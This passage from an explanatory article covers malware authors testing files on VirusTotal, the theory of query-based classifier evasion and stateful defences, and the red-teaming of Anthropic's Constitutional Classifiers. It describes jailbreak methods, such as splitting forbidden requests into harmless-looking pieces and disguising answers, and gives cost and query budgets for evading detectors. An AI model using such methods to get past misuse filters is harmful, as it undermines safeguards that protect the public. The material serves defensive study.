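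A better reason may be that a single upload often goes unnoticed among the millions that VirusTotal receives. Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a Haystack*, found this at Anubis, a public sandbox that ran uploaded programs and reported what they did. They looked up files from twelve well-known campaigns of targeted attacks. In every case, somebody had submitted at least one file before the campaign became public, but nobody had paid attention to it. The gap ranged from one month for Stuxnet to 44 months for Regin.

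These early files were probably not the attackers' own tests. Graziano and colleagues say all of them were already in use somewhere, and several came from large American universities, which may have collected them automatically. But they show that a file can sit in a shared collection for years without anyone recognising what it is.

### Dixon's search for repeat uploaders

In September 2014 Wired reported that Brandon Dixon, an independent security researcher, had watched several hacking groups test malware on VirusTotal. The groups included two well-known teams thought to work for governments. Dixon said he wouldn't have expected a state to test on a public system.

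He worked from the upload data that paying subscribers could see, as IT Security Guru (2014) also reported. According to Wired, this data included the file's name, the time and country of the upload, and a code derived from the uploader's internet address. The code hid the address but showed when two files came from the same one.

Dixon could therefore follow a source that kept sending similar files. Security Affairs' *Analyze VirusTotal Metadata to profile hackers* links the groups he followed to China and Iran. As the groups changed their code, fewer engines flagged it, and victims later submitted some of the tested files to VirusTotal. Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014) adds that some groups reworked old malware this way until it was dangerous again.

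A falling number of flags doesn't prove that the uploader wrote the malware, since a security researcher studying a gang might also upload one version after another. The files that came back from victims are much better evidence, because an outsider is unlikely to have a series of drafts before the attack. Dixon's method could also miss developers who changed internet address between uploads, because each would look like several unrelated people. The groups he found were therefore probably the careless ones.

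### Finding developers automatically

Graziano and colleagues tried to find malware developers without starting from known gangs. They had 32 million submissions to Anubis from 2006 to 2013. They removed bulk uploads from companies and researchers, then files that Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen elsewhere. Further filtering left 121,856 files.

Next they grouped files with very similar contents that people had submitted within a week of each other. A group could grow over several months if each new version resembled the one before. This produced 5,972 groups, averaging 4.5 files each. An expert examined 157 of them by hand and judged that 66 showed a developer at work. The researchers used these examples to train a program that sorted the rest.

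The most useful clues came from the files themselves. A developer's successive files tended to have similar names and mostly identical code, and the timestamp inside each file was often only minutes earlier than the upload. Some programs also tried to contact the network they had just been submitted from. A developer testing remote control would want that connection, but there would be no reason for a victim's sample to make it.

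One malware author built three versions in about 15 minutes, submitting each within a minute of finishing it. The first ran in the sandbox until the time limit. The second had a new check for the sandbox and stopped after five seconds, and the third only adjusted that check. In another case, somebody submitted four versions of a program within a few hours, then another program that contained the fourth version. When the researchers looked up the results on VirusTotal months or years later, no engine recognised the first four submissions, but 37 of 50 flagged the last. That last program contacted the same machine that its author had used to submit it, so the test could have helped investigators find the author.

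The program flagged 3,038 groups as development. Symantec later detected 228 of their files on customers' computers, on average 135 days after the upload, and some of these files reached more than 1,000 machines. The advance warning was shorter than 135 days, because that figure includes the time Symantec needed to write a signature, and some victims may have had the malware much earlier.

### False alarms and missed developers

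When Graziano and colleagues tested their program on the groups that the expert had sorted, it found 97.4% of the developers and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the other groups. In a second test, with 30% of the groups held back, it found every developer but wrongly flagged 11.1% of the other groups. That test covered only about 47 groups, so 11.1% could mean three mistakes out of 27.

About 110 of the 3,038 alarms were false if the 3.7% rate held for the whole collection, or about 340 if the rate was 11.1%. The researchers also checked 20 alarms at random and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out a 10% error rate. No malware author confirmed a case, so all of these figures measure agreement with the researchers' own judgement.

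Some of the 3,038 groups weren't malware projects. Antivirus engines recognised malicious files in only 1,474, and many of the others contained probes, small programs that collect details about the sandbox. The study counted both probes and attack tools as development.

The search must also have missed many developers. It required at least two similar versions of a file, so it could not find someone who tested once. It excluded anyone who had tried the file on VirusTotal first. It left out packed programs, whose contents are compressed or encrypted, because the researchers could not easily check their findings on them. That removed about a third of the remaining files, and probably most of those that had been through a crypter.

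### When an upload gives something away

An upload can expose a tester even when nobody is tracking the source. In March 2021 the security consultant Xavier Mertens examined an attack script he had found on VirusTotal. The script connected to an internet address, which redirected Mertens to a company's website when he opened it. He advised attackers not to use their corporate domain or upload their scripts to VirusTotal, which suggests he thought the company had written the script, perhaps for an authorised security test.

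A new file that few antivirus engines flag on VirusTotal can also come from a victim. In June 2023 the security company Bitdefender described a toolkit for attacking Macs, later called JokerSpy. The Hacker News (2023) reports that an unnamed victim had uploaded the four samples. The earliest dated from 18 April, and about two months later antivirus engines still largely missed them. An analyst who took the low number of flags as a sign that the malware was unfinished would have been wrong.

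### What zero detections can show

A VirusTotal report counts the partners that consider a file harmful, and a count of zero can change by the next day.

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often verdicts change. The researchers chose 14,423 Windows files that VirusTotal first received on 31 August 2018. About half had been flagged by at least one engine, and the rest by none. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

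Of the files with no flags on the first day, 81% drew at least one flag later. This doesn't mean that the engines had missed malware in all those files, because nobody knew which were malicious, and many of the later flags were brief. More than two-thirds of all the verdict changes in the study were part of short-lived switches, in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. Once the researchers removed these, the number of files that never had a flag rose from 1,352 to 5,289.

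A flag from a single engine is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious. Zhu and colleagues found that 50 of 93 academic papers treated a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it. Under that rule, 41.6% of the files in their study would have counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others. Requiring two flags cut that share to 3.1%.

Engine updates accounted for 67% of the changes in verdict. In another 15%, the engine had the same version number and update date on both days, and the researchers could not explain why its verdict changed. This makes a crypter seller's clean scan slightly less impressive, because an engine might have flagged the same file the day before or after.

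An attacker can still learn a lot, though, because the changes are rare. There were about 2.6 million changes among 342 million recorded verdicts, so a given engine changed its verdict on a given file on fewer than 1% of days. An attacker who revises a file in one afternoon can usually assume that a flag disappeared because of the revision. The total across 65 engines is less steady because it changes whenever any engine's verdict does.

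Zhu and colleagues also tested files they already knew to be malicious or harmless. They disguised four ransomware programs and two harmless programs with two commercial tools that protect software from copying. The disguised ransomware came to 120 new files. By the last day, about three-quarters of the engines detected nearly all the ransomware disguised with one tool, but only about a quarter did so with the other. About three-quarters of the engines also flagged at least some of the disguised harmless files, while ordinary harmless programs caused almost no false alarms, so many engines were evidently reacting to the disguise.

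De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo got a similar result in a newer test, in which they crypted the Windows Calculator. A high detection count, like a low one, can therefore be misleading. An honest developer who protects a program from copying may have to persuade dozens of vendors that it is harmless.

### Engines that follow one another

The 65 engines' verdicts are not all independent. Zhu and colleagues found five groups of similar engines, with 16 members in total. The largest group contained Bitdefender, ESET and four others, and any two of its members had nearly the same history of verdicts on about 98% of the files. If each group counts as one engine, the 65 engines supply at most 54 independent verdicts.

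Copying is only one possible explanation. Some of the engines belong to the same company or license the same technology. Zhu and colleagues suggest that others may respond to the same outside blocklist at different speeds. VirusTotal's sharing could have a similar effect, because several vendors may receive a missed sample at the same time and take different amounts of time to act on it.

The researchers also looked for engines that changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit appeared to follow nearly every other engine. But AegisLab and F-Secure changed their verdicts more often than any other engines, so they would often have made a change soon after another engine by chance. In a smaller study of 2,071 Android files, all four looked more like leaders than followers.

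Because of this dependence, an attacker who removes six flags with one change to a file may have defeated one shared engine rather than six separate products. The flags can also return together when that engine's owner issues an update.

### The engine on the website and the product on the desk

Zhu and colleagues installed the desktop products of 36 vendors and scanned the same test files with the computers offline. Every product gave different results from its own vendor's VirusTotal engine for some of the malware. On average, the results differed for 25% of the files disguised with one tool and 29% of those disguised with the other. For ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360, they differed for more than 90% of one set, because the vendors' VirusTotal engines detected most of the ransomware and their desktop products detected none of it.

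The VirusTotal engine caught more malware than the desktop product for 25 of the 36 vendors, but the desktop products usually raised fewer false alarms. Connecting the computers to the internet changed the results for 13 products and narrowed the gap, but the desktop products still caught less malware.

A clean result on VirusTotal therefore gives an attacker some reason to expect a clean scan on victims' computers, at least from most vendors. If VirusTotal still shows ten flags, continuing to revise the file may be wasted effort, since some of those products would already miss it on a victim's computer. However, all 120 malicious files in the test came from four ransomware programs, and the test compared only scans, not behavioural detection.

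### What the record is worth

VirusTotal's reports help honest users decide whether to open a file and help software companies learn which antivirus products wrongly block their programs. The site can't easily withhold verdicts from attackers without also withholding them from these users, and its private scanning service withholds them from both.

In return, defenders get a record of the submitted samples. The 228 files that later turned up on Symantec customers' computers show that such a record is valuable, but only if somebody examines it. Graziano and colleagues estimated that a system like theirs would raise two or three alarms a day, few enough for an analyst to check. Sharing samples also puts honest users at risk. SafeBreach bought a VirusTotal licence to see what a criminal could learn from the service, and searched it for data that malware had already stolen from victims.

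CAV services sell the same kind of verdicts without giving defenders a record of the uploads, although Trend Micro still received Scan4You's address checks. Graziano and colleagues expected that publishing their method might push malware authors towards private scanners. If so, attackers have more reason to pay for secrecy as defenders get better at searching public uploads. Defenders would then see only the careless testers.

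## How many queries it takes to evade a detector: theory and experiments

Suppose an attacker keeps making new versions of a malicious file, and each version has a 1% chance of passing the detector, regardless of whether earlier versions passed. The attacker then needs 100 tries on average. Half of such attackers succeed within 69 tries, and 95% succeed within 300.

At Scan4You's prices, testing 100 versions of a file costs $15 in single scans or uses three cents' worth of the bulk plan. Making the versions costs more than scanning them. The cheapest automated crypt in the Australian advisory costs $25, so 100 would cost $2,500, although a subscription for 40 files a day brings the total below $100.

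Now suppose that the attacker loses an account with every flag, and that a new account costs $5. Success takes an average of 100 tries, 99 of which fail, so the attacker expects to lose $495 and needs almost $1,500 to be 95% sure of success. Evading the detector now costs 33 times as much as with single scans, even though the detector is no more accurate.

This calculation assumes the detector stays fixed and a file that passes in testing will also pass on the victim's computer. It also assumes the tries are independent, which is doubtful for crypted files because they can share a stub. Suppose the vendor already knows half of all stubs and detects every file made with them, while files made with the other half pass 2% of the time. A first try still has a 1% chance of passing. But an attacker who uses one stub for all 300 tries succeeds only about half the time, because every try fails if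 the stub is known.

An attacker who learns from each verdict can need far fewer queries than one who guesses. If a detector tolerates a suspicious feature up to some limit between 1 and 1,000, each verdict can rule out half of the remaining range, so ten verdicts are enough to find the limit. Crypting a file again discards most of what the attacker has learned, so the 1% model fits crypters better than it fits attackers who make small, deliberate changes, who are the subject of most of the theory.

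### Lowd and Meek's spammer

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the problem its standard form. Their attacker can submit any input and see whether the classifier calls it malicious. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and also has an ideal input, such as the spam message that would sell the most. Every change to the ideal input has a cost:

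a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered message, xᵢᵃ is its value in the ideal one, and aᵢ is the weight on changing that feature. The weight is higher for removing the product's name from an advertisement than for removing an ordinary word. The attacker wants the lowest-cost input that passes, or one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest. Lowd and Meek count the problem as solvable if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features (polynomial growth).

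They proved that linear classifiers are solvable in this sense. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. One feature always lowers the total most per unit of cost, so an attacker who finds it needs to change only that one.

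Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder because each can change only once. Working out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is then NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. But Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can manage without knowing this. If all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a message that evades the detector with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

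Some detectors resist this kind of search completely. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that passes exactly two inputs. An attacker who knows the worse one can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. But a detector that flags all but two inputs would be useless to honest users.

They tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words, a typical run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With a list of only 1,000 words, a typical run took between 9,000 and 25,000. The worst run took almost 6.5 million. More than half of the disguised messages changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other in which the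 attacker never found a starting point.

At the rates of Scan4You's bulk plan, 261,000 queries would take three monthly subscriptions and cost $90. If even half of them drew flags at $5 each, the cost would be about $650,000. An attacker who only wanted to get some version through would need far fewer queries, because most of the 261,000 went into keeping the message close to the ideal. A crypter's customer has this easier task, because the program has to work after it unpacks itself but the customer doesn't care what the wrapping looks like.

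### Evasion without a map of the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for numerical features first estimates the classifier's weights, then uses them to evade it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues proved in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that an attacker can often skip the estimation. Their result covers detectors for which either the flagged inputs or the permitted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. Such detectors include linear classifiers and some that flag anything too far from normal.

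Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding one permitted input close to the attacker's original is a much smaller task, because the attacker can leave most of the boundary unexplored as long as the answers prove that no permitted input is much closer.

Suppose the flagged set is convex and the attacker's cost is the weighted sum of changes that Lowd and Meek used. The attacker can find out whether any input below a given cost passes by changing one feature at a time, up and down, which takes at most 2D queries for D features. The attacker repeats this test L times to narrow the range in which the minimum cost must lie. For 1,000 features, an initial range in which the highest cost is 1,000 times the lowest, and a target within 10% of the minimum, L is 7 and the total is at most 14,000 queries. Nelson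 and colleagues also give a faster version, and prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, here 1,000.

A polynomial number of queries can still be too many to be practical. If the permitted set is the convex one, the number of queries the method needs grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. For 1,000 features, that is 10¹⁵ queries, ignoring constant factors.

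The way the attacker measures cost can also make the problem intractable. Suppose the cost is ordinary straight-line distance, so that many tiny changes are cheaper than one large change. If the flagged set is convex, Nelson and colleagues prove that the worst case then requires at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries to get within a fraction ε of the minimum. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 10³⁷. An attacker who accepts twice the minimum cost (ε = 1) faces a lower limit of about 1.3 million. These limits apply to an attacker who insists on a guarantee against the worst possible detector. They don't protect a particular detector from somebody who will settle for any version that passes.

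### What real detectors do differently

Both papers assume a fixed detector, reliable answers and an attacker who knows which features matter. They also let the attacker submit any combination of features. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real query has to be a genuine object, such as an email, and that constructing one with the desired features is generally difficult. The restriction is severe for malware, because an altered program must still run and do its job.

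Antivirus engines meet some of these assumptions better than others. Their verdicts on a given file rarely change from day to day, but vendors keep updating the engines. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter today would be useful tomorrow.

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 antivirus products, ten of them commercial. They queried each product with altered malware, saw only yes-or-no verdicts, and used those verdicts to train a separate model to imitate each product. The imitation models agreed with the real products on 97.43% of test files. They also predicted which parts of a file a product's verdict depended on. ClamAV's signatures are public, so the researchers could check the parts they had identified through their queries. These overlapped with the real signature in 97.39% of the cases where the researchers could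 locate it.

The researchers needed an average of only 66.53 queries and 1.91 seconds for each malware file. If these averages apply to one product at a time, the 120,573 malware files in the collection took about 8 million queries and 64 hours per product. Few hosted services would allow that, but the researchers ran the products on their own computer, with no limit on the rate of queries. Once they had trained a model, they could use it to guide changes to other files without querying the real product at every step. Files altered in this way evaded the products' scans 83.78% of the time on average, compared with 9.43% and 20.87% for two earlier methods that didn't locate the important parts.

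These figures apply to scanning files, not to running them, so behavioural detection might still stop many of the altered files on a victim's computer. The researchers also stopped looking after 20 important points in a file, which keeps the hardest cases from raising the average. They tested only 48 altered programs to see whether they still worked, and 44 did.

Seven months later, the imitation models still agreed with seven updated products on 95.94% of files, down from 97.53%. An imitation model of an antivirus engine therefore seems to stay accurate for months. However, the test used the same collection of files each time, and vendors have little reason to stop detecting old malware, so agreement on new malware might have fallen faster.

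### When a flag costs more than a pass

Researchers who attack image classifiers have usually tried to reduce the total number of queries. An early attack that used only the classifier's decisions needed more than 100,000, and later ones cut this by a factor of ten to a thousand. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total is the wrong measure for a security system. Uploading a harmless picture costs a user almost nothing, whereas a flagged picture may lead to a suspended account. They propose this cost instead:

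cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Every query has a small base cost c₀, and each flagged query adds a larger cost c_flagged. The paper then reports median counts of both kinds of query for existing attacks on a standard image classifier, treating the original picture's class as the forbidden one.

| Attack | Limit on the change to the picture | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
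| OPT | Overall distance | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Overall distance | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| SIGN-OPT | Overall distance | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall distance | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to a pixel value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change to a pixel value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. RayS needs only 328 queries, but at $5 a flag it would cost $1,220 for one picture, and the cheaper HopSkipJump attack would cost $4,765. A low total query count is therefore little evidence that evasion is easy against a system that punishes flags.

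Attackers can also adapt their methods to trigger fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries in exchange for more unflagged ones. The best version of one attack, RayS, cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but made about two to three times as many queries in total. This tradeoff helps the attacker if a flagged query sets them back much more than an unflagged one.

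The trade-off is much worse for attacks that limit overall distance. The new version of HopSkipJump cut flags by a factor of 1.56 but made about 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, or more than a million. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that an unflagged query costs between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much as a flagged one. The new version costs nearly twice as much as the original if the ratio is a thousandth, and about a quarter less if it is a ten-thousandth.

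They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. To find a change that was noticeable but still effective, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned attack needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Facebook's published policy at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. By that standard, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12, which would cost $125 and $60 at $5 per account. These account numbers are calculated, since the detector itself didn't ban anyone.

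The number of flags an account can receive before the attacker loses it matters as much as its price. If the attacker in the opening example loses each account only after seven flags, the expected 99 failures use up about 15 accounts, which cost $75 instead of $495. Since the seventh violation led to only a one-day restriction, a patient attacker could have waited and reused the same account.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the redesigned attacks are too conspicuous, because a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. That is probably right for a service where someone reviews the flags. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries also have a cost, and that these attacks make millions of them for every hundred flags. Debenedetti and colleagues included this base cost in their formula and reported the totals, but often set it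 to zero when designing attacks.

A flagged query carries no penalty (c_flagged is zero) when the attacker uses a counter-antivirus (CAV) service that keeps its promise of secrecy, or an antivirus product that the attacker has cut off from its vendor. By Debenedetti and colleagues' argument, detectors that only their operator can run are the best protected, because the attacker can't query them without being seen.

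### Looking for related queries

An operator who sees every query can also look for signs that someone is searching for an input that evades the detector. An attacker who keeps changing a picture slightly and trying again submits many similar pictures, even if few are flagged. To detect this pattern, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes storing each account's recent queries in a compressed form that places similar pictures close together. The service then measures each new query's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours, and if that distance is too small, it cancels the account.

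The researchers tested two existing attacks on a collection of small colour pictures. Both always succeeded eventually. One took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, and the other took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. If each detection meant buying a new $5 account, a single altered picture would cost $1,440 or almost $32,000. The defence caught each attack about once every 51 queries, nearly as often as it could, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Splitting the work among accounts in advance wouldn't save much, since 14,720 queries at 50 per account still require 295 accounts.

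Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence by disguising each query to look less like the one before. This made the attack harder to detect, but every image transformation they tried still set off at least 100 detections on average. They concluded that an attacker could weaken the defence but not defeat it.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) undermined that conclusion. It tested four such defences, including Chen and colleagues' and a later one called Blacklight, against attacks that adapt to each defence. These attacks did much better than both the standard ones and the disguised queries of 2019. The researchers tried several changes to the defences, but the attacks kept a high success rate. This doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, because the attacks in their tests all succeeded too, and their claim was about how many accounts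 the attacker lost along the way.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer defence that does better against the 2023 attack. The paper reports that the attack still succeeds, but only by adding so much noise to the picture that the result is no longer useful to the attacker. Chen and colleagues also found their own defence sound when they tested it, so the newer defence still needs a test by someone trying to break it.

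False alarms limit all of these defences. Chen and colleagues set theirs to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million. They estimated the rate by feeding in unrelated pictures in random order, but real users upload similar pictures together, so the true rate may be higher. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show an inherent trade-off in which a defence that treats more queries as related catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. They also derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these systems.

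The method also can't detect work that an attacker does elsewhere. Someone who trains an imitation model can prepare an input privately and submit it once. Such inputs don't always work on the real detector, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training the model also requires queries that get flagged. Yang and colleagues avoided such queries because they had the real products on their own computer.

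Two crypted copies of the same malware may have little in common on the surface, so comparing their contents could miss the connection. The detector's operator may then have to rely partly on where the queries come from, as Trend Micro did with Scan4You.

### Random verdicts, delays and hidden scores

A defender can also make each answer less useful, for example by giving a random verdict some of the time. Nelson and colleagues' proofs require a detector that always gives the same answer to the same input, and Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question, so the attacker's guarantees don't apply to a randomized detector.

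In practice, an attacker can often remove the noise by repeating the query. If each verdict is wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. The search then takes three to five times as many queries, which matters if queries are expensive but hardly matters at Scan4You's prices. A defender can make the random choice once for each exact input so that repeating the input doesn't help, but the attacker can then submit slightly different inputs and average their verdicts.

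Chen and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence about what a defender's noise might do, and the evidence is indirect because the attacker added the randomness. One of their attacks already averages the verdicts on many random variations of a picture. It worked better than the original version when the researchers varied the brightness at random, but failed completely when they added certain kinds of random noise.

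Random verdicts can also help the attacker directly. Suppose the detector in the opening example reverses 10% of its verdicts. A version then passes 10.8% of the time, and the attacker expects a pass after about nine tries instead of 100. That pass helps little in a private test, because the victim's detector will produce a new verdict. But on a hosted service, a pass gives the attacker the forbidden content. The defender could apply the randomness only to inputs that would otherwise pass, but then all the resulting errors would fall on honest users.

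Delaying verdicts works better against attackers who use each answer to choose the next query than against those who guess. Yang and colleagues' 66.53 queries took less than two seconds. If every answer took an hour, the same search would take nearly three days if each query depended on the previous answer, and the vendor might update the engine in that time. An attacker who guesses can submit 300 versions at once and get all the verdicts in an hour.

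A service can also answer queries immediately and delay only the punishment. Chen and colleagues suggest banning an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query revealed the attack. The delay plausibly helps, but their detection counts don't measure how much. The account also keeps working in the meantime, so the attacker may get what they want before the ban.

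The case for withholding scores is stronger, because scores guide an attacker's changes. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that attacks are harder to detect when the classifier reveals its confidence. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would return such scores. They add that existing score-based attacks would be easy to notice, because these attacks start from the forbidden input and every query is flagged until one succeeds.

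Hiding the score protects a detector less than it once did, because attacks that use only verdicts now need far fewer queries. The 11 antivirus products in Yang and colleagues' study returned only a verdict of malicious or benign, and that was enough to train the imitation models.

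## Constitutional Classifiers: an AI misuse filter under repeated probing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed results from people trying to get past its misuse filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers screen requests to Claude and Claude's answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They run on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so an attacker can't install their own copy.

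Claude is also trained to refuse such requests, but that training alone stops few prepared attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 machine-written prompts, which included many of the most effective attacks then known. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

### From written rules to a classifier

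The "constitution" is a written list of rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Anthropic has Claude write many requests and answers for each category. It translates some of them into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the results. It also adds a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor so that the classifiers learn not to flag ordinary questions.

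A classifier trained this way can flag wording that nobody has used before, which a signature can't do. Anthropic can also change the rules, generate new examples and retrain without waiting for samples of real misuse.

The first version had two classifiers. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as Claude produced it and could stop it partway through.

A success rate of 4.4% would be poor protection against someone who needed only one answer, since an attacker trying such prompts at random would get one through after about 23 attempts on average. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden questions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic reasons that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits it can't be confident of this,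 because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype filter. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one method. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, a difference that could be due to chance. It raised computing costs by 23.7%.

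From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 people who got past at least one question, and they held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed in parts of the last answer. The methods of the other two didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

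The 339 were people who had already had some success. Altogether 13,960 people tried the system, in more than 800,000 chats.

Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Participants also learned whether each answer was good enough, because Claude compared it with one from a model without safeguards. The grading criteria in the research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) are whether an answer covers enough topics on a list, shows technical understanding and offers concrete steps. A real attacker could judge an answer only by trying to follow it.

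Prize money may also have helped produce successful attacks. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and the first complete successes came three days later. The test can't show whether the prizes attracted better attackers or the same people needed more time.

### What the January 2026 version changed

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in a filter that checked requests and answers separately. An attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless to a classifier that checked it without the request.

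*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the answer together with the request. This cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to check the answers. To save money, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that checked all traffic first and sent about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. Its flags led only to a closer check, so it could flag many harmless exchanges without refusing honest users.

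The researchers then found a way to make the first check almost free. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, Claude computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it needs anyway to produce its answer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

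p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would take about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would take about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training examples are labelled only as harmful or harmless overall. If two answers began with the same harmless paragraph and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm for that paragraph. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to tokens that the probe scored as very likely harmful, which let it score the shared opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

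In the final version, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works better than either part because the two make different mistakes. The researchers measured this on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts. The people who wrote those attempts were presumably trying to beat other classifiers, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who set out to evade the probe.

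Anthropic paid outsiders to red-team each version, meaning to attack it in search of weaknesses. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the guarded model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
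| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%.

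The new version improved less than the last comparison suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the final version cut refusals by only about a third. Both intermediate versions refused a smaller share of traffic than the final one.

The fall in vulnerabilities is also less certain than it looks, because the final test found only one. If the final version had been as weak as the separate classifiers, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of finding one. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes along the way.

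Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but whether that is true depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The high-risk vulnerability would seem to meet that definition, since it yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions. Anthropic's claim holds under the stricter requirement that a single method get detailed enough answers to all eight.

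### Human testers and automated query budgets

A classifier that survived these tests could still fail against an attacker with a larger query budget. If attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts that all failed to get all eight answers would show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about one in 66,000. At that upper limit, a million attempts of the same kind would succeed about 15 times on average.

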